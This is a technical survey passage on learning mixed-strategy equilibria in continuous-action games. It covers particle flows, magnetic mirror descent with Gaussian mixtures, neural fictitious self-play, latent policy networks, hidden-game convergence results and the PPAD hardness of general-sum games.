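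Suppose in the running example that player 1 has one point, x = 0.2, and player 2 has points at 1 and −1 with weights 0.75 and 0.25, as in the solution on the nine-point grid. Let η and γ both be 0.1. Player 1's slope is −0.3, so x moves to 0.17. Against 0.17, player 2 does slightly better with 1 than with −1, so the weight on 1 begins to rise. Both x and the weight oscillate with shrinking amplitude, and after 20 steps x is 0.195 and the weight on 1 is 0.78. Player 2's points stay at the ends of the interval throughout, because the gradient pushes them outwards.

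Wang and Chizat (2023) point out in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* that updating the weights and moving the points both matter. If only the weights change, the points form a fixed grid, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. If only the points move, every weight stays at 1/K. Player 2's weight of 0.78 is 39/50, so an exact solution with equal weights would take 50 points instead of two.

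When K is large, we can picture the mixture as a density p(x) that changes over time. The two updates become one equation, written here for an action with a single coordinate:

∂p/∂t = −γ ∂/∂x (pV′) + ηp(V − V̄),

where V̄ is the average of V under p. The first term carries probability along the line towards better actions. Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein flow, after a distance between distributions that counts how far probability has to travel. The second term is a Fisher–Rao flow, which raises the density where an action does better than average and lowers it elsewhere. The combination is a Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao flow. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, describe the second term as letting probability "teleport" from bad strategies to better ones. A point stuck in a poor region doesn't have to cross a valley of low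 payoffs, since its weight can pass to another point.

But another point has to be in the right place. Suppose player 2's two points start at 0.95 and 1 and player 1 starts at 0.75. Both of player 2's points drift to 1 and stay there, and player 1 stays at 0.75, the best reply. Changing the weights does nothing when the points coincide. Exploitability is 5.5 because player 2 could do far better at −1, but following the gradients never moves a point there.

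### What the convergence proofs cover

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming infinitely many points, spread over the whole strategy set from the start. They also assume smooth payoffs and strategy sets without edges, such as a circle or a sphere. They prove that under these conditions, for any ε > 0, the players' mixtures averaged over a run form an ε-equilibrium if the points move slowly enough relative to the weights and the run has the right length.

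The required ratio γ/η shrinks slightly faster than ε², so halving the error requires moving the points at least four times as slowly, which makes the run at least twice as long. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge that their proof treats the movement of the points as a small disturbance of the weight updates, so it cannot explain why moving them helps. In practice, they found that much faster movement worked better. They also prove that a finite set of points follows the infinite version more closely over any fixed period as the number of points grows, but the number needed may be exponential in the dimension.

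Averaging also requires more storage, because the average of T mixtures of K moving points has KT points. That is a lot to store if each point is a neural network. In their experiments, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues averaged the weights but not the positions.

In random polynomial games where each player chooses a point on a sphere, updating only the weights did about as well as updating the actions and weights together in low dimensions, but much worse in high ones. In a second experiment, mixtures of image generators were trained against networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. With more than five generators and more than two opposing networks, the mixture trained as fast as a single standard pair, and each generator specialised in certain kinds of images. Updating the weights as well as the networks' parameters gave only a slight improvement over updating the parameters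 alone.

Wang and Chizat prove a result about the final mixture, which needs no averaging. Their key change is to use the gradient at the place where a step ends instead of where it begins. In the game xy, this means

x′ = x + γy′ and y′ = y − γx′.

The squared distance from the equilibrium is now divided by 1 + γ² at each step, so the players spiral inwards. Each step requires solving a small equilibrium problem. Mirror prox is a version that needs less computation. It takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position. On xy it multiplies the squared distance by 1 − γ² + γ⁴, which is close to dividing it by 1 + γ² when γ is small.

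Their theorem says that the error of the full version shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, under these conditions:

- The strategy sets wrap around at the edges, as angles do, and the payoff's second derivatives don't change abruptly.
- The game has exactly one equilibrium, and it has finite support.
- Against the equilibrium opponent, only the support points earn the best payoff, and the payoff curves strictly downwards around each of them.
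- The players start close enough to the equilibrium.

There may be more points than the equilibrium has, in which case the extra ones merge with the others or their weights go to zero. For mirror prox, Wang and Chizat prove the same result only when the two numbers are equal. The theorem does not cover the running example, because player 2's equilibrium actions lie at the ends of an interval.

To satisfy the last condition, they suggest a warm-up phase that holds many points fixed and uses averaged weights. This guarantees a good enough start, but the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for a grid.

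The ordinary update often converges as well, as in the run above, where the curvature of player 1's payoff damps the swings. Wang and Chizat found the same in games with random payoffs. They also constructed a game in which it doesn't converge. Player 1 minimises

sin(4πx) + sin(4πy) + 2cos(2πx + 2πy),

and player 2 maximises it. In equilibrium, player 1 mixes 3/8 and 7/8 equally and player 2 mixes 1/8 and 5/8 equally. If the points are already in these places, all the slopes are zero whatever the weights are, so the points don't move. The payoffs between them are 2 and −2 in the pattern of matching pennies, where multiplicative weights spiral away from the equilibrium. Mirror prox converged in this game.

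Smoothness seems to matter in practice. In one experiment, Wang and Chizat trained a small two-layer network to separate five data points by treating the task as a game between the network's neurons and the weights on the data. With a smooth activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), the error fell exponentially towards zero. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero, the error fell at first and then hovered around 0.001.

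### Adding noise

Another approach is Langevin dynamics, in which each point follows its gradient and also takes a small random step. With many points, this amounts to rewarding each player for entropy, a measure of how spread out a strategy is, with the strength of the reward set by a temperature τ. The game with this reward has a unique equilibrium, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that if the dynamics converge, they converge to it. This equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error roughly proportional to τ.

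However, its strategies always cover the whole strategy set. In the running example, player 1's payoff against player 2's equilibrium mixture is −0.48 − 2(x − 0.2)². The best response with the entropy reward has a density proportional to e^(−2(x − 0.2)²/τ), a bell curve around 0.2 with variance τ/4. At τ = 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.05. Lowering the temperature τ narrows the curve but can slow or prevent convergence.

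For years it was unclear whether the noisy dynamics converge. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropic mean-field min-max games* (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch, 2024) describes earlier proofs by Ma and Ying (2022) and Lu (2023) for dynamics in which one player adapts faster than the other. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) still listed the case of equal speeds as an open problem and studied a time-averaged version instead.

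Three papers from 2026 give a mixed answer. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system* proves fast convergence from starting points near the equilibrium. *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* extends the study of convergence near the equilibrium to unbounded strategy sets. *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* gives a counterexample in which players who start further from the equilibrium oscillate at low temperature. A small error requires a low temperature, so the counterexample concerns the case that matters most.

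Global convergence holds if the probabilities change but the points stay fixed. Lascu and colleagues penalise each player in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of their strategy from a fixed reference distribution. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Let D be the sum of the KL divergences between the equilibrium strategies and the current ones. The payoff terms can't make D grow, because no player gains by leaving the equilibrium, and a penalty of strength τ makes D shrink at least as fast as e^(−τt). Exploitability in the penalised game then falls at least as fast as e^(−τt/2).

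With τ = 0.05, D halves about every 14 units of time. The result holds without averaging, and both players adapt at the same speed. But the starting distribution must cover the whole strategy set, so a program would need a grid. Lascu and colleagues describe finding explicit convergence rates as an open problem for the combined flow, in which the points also move.

### Solving the restricted game while its actions move

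Martin and Sandholm's method, SISAMS, starts from double oracle instead, but keeps a fixed number of actions per player. Double oracle solves the restricted game exactly and searches the full game for a best response, and both steps take a lot of computation. SISAMS replaces the first with a small change to the weights, in the direction that most reduces the restricted game's exploitability. It replaces the second with a small change to the existing actions, in the direction that raises their payoff.

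The weight update moves both players' weights to reduce the same quantity, exploitability, so it doesn't cycle as gradient play does. In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table, exploitability is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. If the actions stay fixed and the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights converge to an equilibrium of the game restricted to those actions. Martin and Sandholm have no convergence proof for the full method, which also moves the actions.

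They considered moving only the action that currently earns the most, but the others would then never improve. They therefore rank a player's actions by payoff and weight each action's gradient by its rank, so with three actions, the best one's gradient counts three times as much as the worst one's. This lets every action improve while still encouraging the actions to specialise.

The method ran for 100,000 iterations on games that include Parrilo's guessing game, a Blotto game, an all-pay auction and an auction of three chopsticks, in which a bidder must win two to get any value. In the guessing game, where player 1 must mix −1 and 1, the method converged when player 1 had at least two actions. Across the games, larger supports generally gave lower exploitability. With one action per player, the method reduces to plain gradient play, and exploitability stayed high.

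The auction and Blotto results apply to smoothed versions of those games. In the smoothed all-pay auction, a bidder who bids 0.05 more than a single rival wins only 73% of the time. The method can handle jumps in payoff by estimating slopes from random perturbations, but these experiments did not test that.

### Pulling strategies towards a magnet

SISAMS and the particle methods above need the payoff's gradient, or many evaluations to estimate it, and their tests are one-shot games. Kubíček and colleagues designed Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization (MMPO) for sequential games in which a program learns only from playing. It builds on magnetic mirror descent, a method for finite games that penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy called the magnet. If action k earns qₖ and has probability mₖ under the magnet, the best strategy with a penalty of strength λ gives it a probability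 proportional to

mₖ e^(qₖ/λ).

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 and a magnet that weights two actions equally, an advantage of 0.1 raises the better action's probability to 62%. Without the penalty, the probability would rise to 100%, and the players would start switching actions repeatedly in response to each other.

For a fixed magnet, the penalised game has a single solution, but it is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. Regularised Nash dynamics, a related method, solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new magnet and repeats. Researchers have used methods of this kind to reach superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with discrete actions.

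Kubíček and colleagues extend the idea to Gaussians. If a player's Gaussian and its magnet have the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is

(μ − μ_M)²/(2σ²),

where μ and μ_M are the means. The penalty therefore acts like a spring that pulls the mean towards the magnet. In the game xy, expected payoffs depend only on the two means. Suppose the spring has stiffness λ/σ² = 2 and the magnet starts at (0.5, 0). The solutions are then as follows.

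| Magnet updates | Mean of player 1 | Mean of player 2 | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.447 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.064 | −0.352 | 0.358 | 0.416 |

The distance falls by about 11% with each update, although exploitability rises at first. Kubíček and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. In a game whose payoff is concave in player 1's action and convex in player 2's, with all standard deviations fixed at σ and a large enough penalty, the magnets get no further from the equilibrium at any update and converge to strategies with exploitability of at most

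(M₁ + M₂)σ²/2,

where Mᵢ is the largest absolute value of the payoff's second derivative in player i's action. The bound is the price of never playing the mean exactly. Noise of standard deviation σ changes an average payoff by at most Mσ²/2, so removing it can gain each player no more than that. For the payoff −x² + xy + y², both second derivatives are 2 in absolute value, and σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.02. The bound is tight here, because each player gains exactly 0.01 by always choosing 0. For xy it is zero.

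The theorem assumes that the program solves each penalised game exactly, and it applies only to games that have a pure equilibrium. It therefore gives no guarantee for games that require a mixture, which are the reason for using several Gaussians.

### Several Gaussians in one network

In MMPO, a neural network takes the current situation as input and outputs K Gaussians and a probability for each. The program picks a Gaussian according to these probabilities and draws an action from it. An action such as folding in poker is an option without a Gaussian. The strategy is a behaviour policy, whereas PSRO mixes whole policies.

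The program trains by self-play. If an action turns out better than expected, the program raises the probability of the Gaussian it came from and shifts that Gaussian towards the action. Both changes use the rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. The loss also includes a small reward for entropy and the penalty for moving away from the magnet, a copy of the network's earlier policy. In the experiments, the program replaced the magnet every 500 updates in one-shot games and every 1,000 in sequential ones.

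The KL divergence between two mixtures of Gaussians has no simple formula, so MMPO uses an upper bound. The bound is the divergence between the two sets of weights plus the weighted average of the divergences between matching Gaussians. Shifting a Gaussian's mean by a given amount produces a larger divergence when the Gaussian is narrower. A shift of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 if σ is 1 but 0.5 if σ is 0.1. For the hold'em experiment, Kubíček and colleagues cut the penalty on the Gaussians to a tenth of the penalty on the weights, because the Gaussian penalty had kept the means from moving in early runs.

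The first experiments tested the magnet by itself, on xy and on two related games with pure equilibria. When a neural network learned from sampled play, the magnet lowered exploitability by at least a factor of ten. When the players learned from sampled play without a neural network, exploitability ended around 0.01 with the magnet, but the players drifted to the most exploitable strategies without it.

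### Against fixed grids and PSRO

One of the test games suits a mixture of Gaussians especially well. Both players choose a number from −2 to 2 and get a bonus for being very close to −1 or 1. The payoff also includes the product (x − 0.4)(y − 0.4), which lets the opponent exploit a player whose average differs from 0.4. In equilibrium, both players choose 1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. An action 0.1 away from the nearer of these numbers earns only 61% of the bonus, and one 0.2 away earns 14%. Magnetic mirror descent on an evenly spaced grid could not get arbitrarily close to the equilibrium when the grid did not include −1 and 1.

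MMPO reliably came close with three Gaussians. With two, which should be enough, the result depended on where they started. If all the Gaussians start above 1, only very strong exploration would bring one to −1. This is the same trap as in the running example, and Kubíček and colleagues note that it affects any method that moves actions by gradients. They suggest restarting Gaussians that have collapsed onto each other but did not test this. Martin and Sandholm propose a similar reset for actions with very low weights.

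Grids did better on xy, where any mixture with mean zero is an equilibrium strategy. A symmetric grid can represent such a mixture exactly, while sampling noise kept MMPO slightly away from equilibrium. In a game by Glicksberg and Gross whose equilibrium has infinite support, the grid worked best with six actions and got worse with more. Kubíček and colleagues attribute this to the entropy reward, which forces some probability onto every action. A Gaussian can move to a place where that probability does less harm.

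In the same game, PSRO came closer to the equilibrium than MMPO because it adds a new Gaussian policy at every iteration, while MMPO fixes K in advance and had four Gaussians throughout. Raising K allows finer mixtures but slows training, because the program has to learn about more actions.

The sequential tests were two small poker games with continuous bets (Kuhn and Leduc) and Blotto games of three and five turns. In these games, MMPO matched or beat PSRO with several times fewer samples. It also needed less computing time than PSRO and did better than neural fictitious self-play. With longer training, however, PSRO ended closer to equilibrium, again because its mixture had grown. PPO with a single Gaussian learned slightly faster than MMPO but stayed further from equilibrium in every game except Leduc.

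The speed advantage depends partly on PSRO's settings, such as how long it trains each best response. The final differences are also uncertain outside Kuhn poker, the only one of these games with exact exploitability figures. For the others, Kubíček and colleagues estimated exploitability by training an opponent against each strategy. Their estimates for some Blotto strategies were negative, although true exploitability cannot be negative.

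## Can one policy network stand in for a mixture?

PSRO gives a player a list of networks and a probability for each, and the player has to draw one network at the start of every game. A single behaviour policy, which randomises at each decision instead, would be easier to store and run. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixture of policies with a behaviour policy that gives every possible course of play the same probability, whatever the other players do. Perfect recall means that the player never forgets their own earlier moves or anything they have observed. Robert Aumann extended the result in 1964 to infinite games, including games with continuous actions.

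### Weighting policies by how often they reach a situation

Suppose a player draws policy A or policy B with probability 1/2 each. A starts with the move L with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, so the player starts with L in half of all games. A accounts for 90% of those games, so after L the equivalent behaviour policy follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

If, after L, A plays "up" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the behaviour policy plays "up" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The sequence "L, then up" then has probability 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37, the same as under the mixture. Weighting A and B equally after L would lower this probability to 0.25.

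In general, let wₖ be the probability of drawing policy πₖ, and let xₖ(s) be the product of the probabilities that πₖ gives to the player's own moves on the way to situation s. The behaviour policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

Σₖ wₖ xₖ(s) πₖ(s, a) / Σₖ wₖ xₖ(s).

The opponents' moves and chance events do not appear in the formula because they are equally likely whichever policy the player has drawn.

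Without perfect recall, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a player moves left or right twice but cannot remember the first move when making the second. A mixture of "left both times" and "right both times" always produces two matching moves. A behaviour policy must use the same probabilities for the second move whatever the first one was, so if it goes left half the time at each step, the moves differ in half of all games. *Game Theory* (2015), an open textbook, gives a similar example with one player and four outcomes. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is also necessary for behaviour policies to be as powerful as mixed ones.

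Suppose each network's only input is the current screen of a video game. A mixture of such networks can pick a plan at random and stick to it for a whole game, because the initial draw acts as a memory. A single network needs some other memory to do this. If the player draws one policy and keeps it for ten games against the same opponent, those games are effectively one long game, and the single network's memory must span all ten.

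### Why averaging the weights is not mixing

Averaging the weights of the two networks can produce a policy unlike either of them. For example, a network could multiply an input of 1 by a weight a, multiply the result by a weight b, and play the answer. The networks with a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both play 1, so every mixture of them also plays 1, but the network with their average weights, a = b = 0, plays 0.

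Averaging the outputs gives the right answer here but fails when the networks play different actions. In the running example, player 2's average action, 0.56, is a poor substitute for the mixture of 1 and −1. To mix policies, a program has to average their action probabilities, using the weights from Kuhn's theorem.

### Learning the average by imitation

Computing those weights exactly requires going through every situation in the game and storing every policy. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, avoid both with neural fictitious self-play, in which each agent trains two networks. The first learns a best response to the other agents by reinforcement learning. The second learns to imitate the agent's past best responses, and its output approximates the average policy of fictitious play.

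In their experiments, an agent plays its best-response network in 10% of games and its average network in the rest. It records its moves only in those 10% of games and trains the average network to imitate them. If policies A and B above had each been the best response for half of the training, about 90% of the recorded moves after L would come from A, so the average network would learn the 0.9 weight without computing it. This is only approximate in practice, because the opponents also change during training, so A and B may have reached a given situation at different rates.

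The memory for these moves has a fixed size, so new records must replace old ones. Heinrich and Silver use reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of being in memory. When they kept only the most recent moves, training in Leduc poker diverged. Progress stalled when players used the best response in half of all games rather than 10%. With the original settings, exploitability fell to 0.06, a level that an exact version of the method reaches after about 1,000 iterations.

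Heinrich and Silver also trained agents with deep Q-learning alone and fitted a second network to those agents' average behaviour. Neither the final policies nor the averages came close to an equilibrium. The two researchers attribute this to the training data, since these agents always play their latest policy and see only a narrow, fast-changing set of situations.

In limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, their program lost to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 13.6, 17.4 and 52.1 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Folding every hand would lose 750. The version that played these matches always took the average network's most probable action. In tests during training, it lost about 20 per hand to one of the three programs, while the version that randomised lost about 50. As with Littman's soccer policies, though, results against fixed opponents do not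 measure the exploitability of a policy that never randomises.

Imitation can also be slow. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, exact fictitious play converged within 200 iterations, while the neural version took more than 3,000.

### Turning noise into actions

In these poker games, the average network only has to output a probability for each of a few actions, such as folding or raising. With continuous actions, it would have to describe a distribution over a continuous range, possibly with many peaks. A latent policy instead takes a random number z as an extra input and outputs one action. Drawing a new z can give a different action, so the network defines a distribution without outputting any probabilities.

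Player 2's equilibrium strategy in the running example (1 with probability 0.78, otherwise −1) needs only two hidden units. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let ReLU(t) be t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The network

y = 1 − 200 ReLU(z − 0.775) + 200 ReLU(z − 0.785)

plays 1 when z is below 0.775 and −1 when z is above 0.785. In between it slides from 1 to −1, because the output of such a network can't jump. One draw in a hundred lands on this ramp and produces an action that player 2 does not want. The ramp costs player 2 less than 0.003 against the best reply, and larger weights would make it steeper and reduce the cost.

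Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *Finding Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of Continuous-Action Games without Gradients Using Randomized Policy Networks*, trained networks of this kind that also take the player's observation as input. Unlike a mixture of Gaussians, such a network has no fixed number of peaks. On the other hand, it provides no formula for the probability of an action, which many reinforcement learning methods need. Martin and Sandholm instead add a small random change v to all the weights θ, subtract the same change, and compare the two payoffs. The step is in the direction

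v · (u(θ + σv) − u(θ − σv)) / (2σ),

where σ sets the size of the change. On average this follows the gradient of a slightly smoothed payoff, so the method needs only payoffs and can handle auctions, where payoffs jump. An earlier method, DeepFP, trained an additional network to predict payoffs because its designers thought that latent policies couldn't be trained directly without gradients.

Martin and Sandholm varied the number of random inputs and measured exploitability over 100 million steps, with 20 runs per setting. In every game that has no pure equilibrium, networks without random inputs did badly. The number of random inputs needed depended on the game.

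| Game | Equilibrium | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blotto with three battlefields | spread over a two-dimensional set of allocations | one helped slightly, two or more worked well |
| Chopstick auction (three bids) | uniform over the surface of a tetrahedron | two did about as well as more |
| Visibility game (one number) | a density on an interval | one worked, more converged faster |

In the chopstick auction, a bid is three numbers, but the equilibrium bids lie on a two-dimensional surface. Martin and Sandholm conclude that the dimension of the equilibrium distribution matters, rather than the dimension of the action. In the visibility game, each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and earns the distance up to the next higher number, or up to 1 if there is none. Training there was faster with more random inputs than the action has dimensions, so the dimension of the equilibrium is better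 used as a minimum for the number of random inputs than as a target.

In principle one random number is always enough, because its odd and even digits can serve as two independent random numbers. But a small network with a continuous output cannot separate the digits, so the finding is about what such networks can represent and learn. The networks tested had two hidden layers of ten units each. Martin and Sandholm estimated exploitability by trying best responses on a grid, which had 231 allocations for Blotto, so the true exploitability may be higher.

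Their method also handled a version of Blotto in which both players learn their randomly drawn budgets before choosing. A single network learned a strategy for all budgets, while a list of weighted points would need new points for each pair of budgets.

### One wide network instead of many small ones

The payoff is usually neither concave nor convex in a network's weights, so the classical theorems do not guarantee a pure equilibrium when players choose weights. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by looking at the distributions that the networks produce. If one player's network produces a half-and-half mixture of two distributions, the expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from each. This holds for either player, so the payoff is bilinear in the players' distributions, however complicated it is in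 the weights.

The argument has three steps. First, the payoff is bilinear when players can mix networks, so the game has a value under mild conditions. Second, some finite mixture with equal weights comes within ε of this value, by the sampling argument for finite supports. Third, one wide network can reproduce that mixture almost exactly.

The construction for the last step works like the two-unit network above. A wide network mixes K small networks, each of which turns one random number into an action, by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces. If z falls in the third piece, the wide network stretches that piece to the full interval and runs the third small network on the result. Steep ramps switch between the small networks at the boundaries. If each small network has p′ parameters, the wide one needs K(p′ + 6). If the small networks' weights are limited to R and the wide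 network's weights may be as large as KR, the probability of any event under the wide network differs from its probability under the mixture by at most 1/R.

The theorem says that for any ε, there are two networks with p parameters each that form an approximate equilibrium, with an error of about ε plus a term that shrinks as the weight limit grows. But the guarantee covers only deviations to smaller networks. From here on, let R be the weight limit of the large networks. The deviating networks may have about

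p′ = (ε/2D) √(p / ln(4LR√p/ε)) − 6

parameters, each no larger than Rp′/p. Here D is the range of the payoffs and L limits how fast the payoff changes with the weights. The square root appears because the size of the mixture, K, grows roughly in proportion to p′, and the wide network has to hold K networks of that size.

Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, ε is 0.1, L is 10, and each player has a network with a billion parameters. If the weights may be as large as 3.6 million, the guarantee covers opponents with about 280 parameters, each at most 1 in size. The guarantee relies on a mixture of about 3.5 million networks. An opponent with an ordinary-sized network might still exploit the equilibrium strategy heavily.

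Gidel and colleagues argue that limits on players are often realistic. The best way to play StarCraft II, for instance, depends on whether players can perform 10 or 100 actions per second. AlphaStar also used latent policies, with a random input that described how to open the game and came from records of human play. Their argument is a reasonable defence of studying limited players, but real opponents have no limit equivalent to 280 parameters. The proof requires ReLU networks with a single random input, and it shows that the equilibrium exists but not that training finds it.

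Their experiment tests whether training can find one. They trained a single pair of networks on Blotto with three battlefields and equal forces, replacing the jump in the payoff with a smooth curve. Each network had four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 random inputs, so the theorem does not cover them. To estimate exploitability, they drew 5,000 allocations from a trained network and searched for the best reply by gradient ascent. The gain from the best reply they found, averaged over 40 runs, fell during training. The networks learned to avoid splitting forces evenly or sending nearly everything to one battlefield, since an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields beats either allocation.

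### When gradient training converges

Researchers have studied the training question in hidden games, where a function, such as a neural network, maps each player's parameters to outputs, and a simpler game determines the payoffs from those outputs. The outputs can be the probabilities with which players choose their actions in a finite game. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 could show heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the parameter player 1 trains. Player 2's probability q depends on its own parameter in the same way, and each player follows the gradient of its payoff with respect to its own parameter.

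Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, proved that games of this kind have a conserved quantity, much like energy in physics, when the steps are infinitely small. In hidden matching pennies it is equivalent to

1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)).

At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2, this equals 8, its lowest possible value. If the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the value stays at 10.25, so they never reach the equilibrium. Both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Their averages over time converge to 1/2, so a player could save networks throughout training and mix them.

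With more than two actions per player, the path need not be a simple loop, but under suitable conditions it repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. For S-shaped functions like the one above, Flokas and colleagues proved that the otherwise conserved quantity never falls when steps have finite size, so players who start away from the equilibrium can't converge to it.

Training can also get stuck. Suppose player 1's probability of heads has a local peak of 0.4 as a function of θ, and player 1 starts near it. Player 2 responds to the shortage of heads by showing heads almost always, which gives player 1 a reason to show more heads. But player 1's probability of heads rises only to 0.4, where the gradient vanishes. Always showing heads would gain player 1 about 1.2, but small changes in θ cannot raise the probability further. Flokas and colleagues call a starting point "safe"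 if each player can reach its equilibrium probability from there by steadily increasing or decreasing its current probability.

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021), by the same three researchers, showed that safe starting points lead to a solution if the hidden payoff is convex in the minimiser's outputs and concave in the maximiser's, and strictly so for at least one player at every point. Matching pennies does not meet the strictness condition because its payoff is linear in each player's probability.

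A small penalty on the squared outputs adds the missing curvature but shifts the solution. In matching pennies, penalties of 0.05p² and 0.05q² move the equilibrium from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.487, 0.512), which has an exploitability of 0.05 in the original game. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but shifts the solution further. The entropy reward for particle methods involves the same tradeoff.

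These results assume that separate parameters control each output, but in an ordinary neural network most weights affect all the outputs. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption by rescaling the gradient steps, and gives explicit convergence rates.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that ordinary gradient steps converge when the players take turns updating two-layer networks with smooth activation functions. The hidden payoff must be strongly curved for both players, so games such as matching pennies again need an added penalty. With suitable random starting weights and wide enough networks, the error shrinks exponentially with high probability.

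A wide enough network avoids rank collapse, a general form of the trap at p = 0.4. In rank collapse, there is at least one direction in which no small change to the weights moves the outputs. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a wide enough network starts far from collapse and that training ends before the weights move far enough to cause it. The required width is of order n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is about ten million hidden units, ignoring constants. Networks in practice are usually much narrower and deeper, so the theorem does not explain why gradient training worked in the Blotto experiments.

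### One network for a whole population

A single network can also store a population without blending its policies. *NeuPL* (2022) trains one network whose inputs are the current situation and a mixture of opponents, σ. Each policy in the population is this network with a different σ, trained as a best response to that mixture. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with a hammer, for example, the network would learn to play hammer when σ puts equal weight on the policies for rock, paper and scissors.

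Unlike PSRO, NeuPL keeps training all its policies together, so a skill learned against one mixture can help against another. This may be why it had the lowest exploitability at the earliest checkpoint in the Goofspiel tests by Zhang and colleagues. But the policies share weights, so training one can change the others. If the program uses the payoff table to choose the mixtures, it has to keep re-estimating the table.

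A later version, Simplex-NeuPL, also trains against randomly drawn mixtures of the population's policies. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, the aim is a policy that can respond well to any such mixture, including mixtures of weak opponents that an equilibrium would leave out.

To play a mixture with NeuPL, a player draws one of the stored values of σ at the start of a game and keeps it until the end. The draw works like the random input of a latent policy, except that the meta-strategy explicitly sets the probability of each value. A player can therefore change the mixture without retraining the network.

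## What changes with several players or partly shared interests?

Most of the guarantees so far rely on properties that two-player zero-sum games have and most other games lack. A two-player zero-sum game has a single value, so each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and if the game is finite, a linear program can find an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If (p, q) and (p′, q′) are equilibria, then so is (p, q′), because p guarantees player 1 at least the value and q′ limits player 1 to at most the value. Two programs can therefore compute their strategies separately and still form an equilibrium.

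This fails when interests overlap. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each keeps to its left or its right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, and so is a half-and-half mixture by each robot, which earns each robot 0.5 on average. If one robot's program finds "both left" and the other's finds "both right", each has computed a valid equilibrium, but the robots block each other and earn 0. The exploitability of the pair is 2. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, point out that a Nash equilibrium therefore no longer works as a recommendation to an individual player, since its guarantees hold only if everyone plays the same one.

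Payoffs that add up to zero don't help once there are three players, because we can turn the corridor game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the robots' total.

### When the finite game is itself hard

A grid, a restricted game and a table of policies all leave a finite game to solve. If that game is general-sum, meaning payoffs need not add up to zero, nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. In 2009, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Chen, Deng and Teng, published proofs that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

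PPAD is a class of search problems that always have solutions. In a typical one, the solver is given a description of a huge network of one-way paths and the start of one path, and must find an end of any path. The given path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. "Complete" means that an efficient algorithm for finding Nash equilibria could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently, which most researchers doubt is possible.

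The difficulty remains even with simple payoffs or perfect information. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves hardness for two-player games in which all payoffs are 0 or 1 and each row and column of a player's table has at most three 1s. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) finds that in two-player games that move between states with nothing hidden, even approximate equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute if strategies depend only on the current state.

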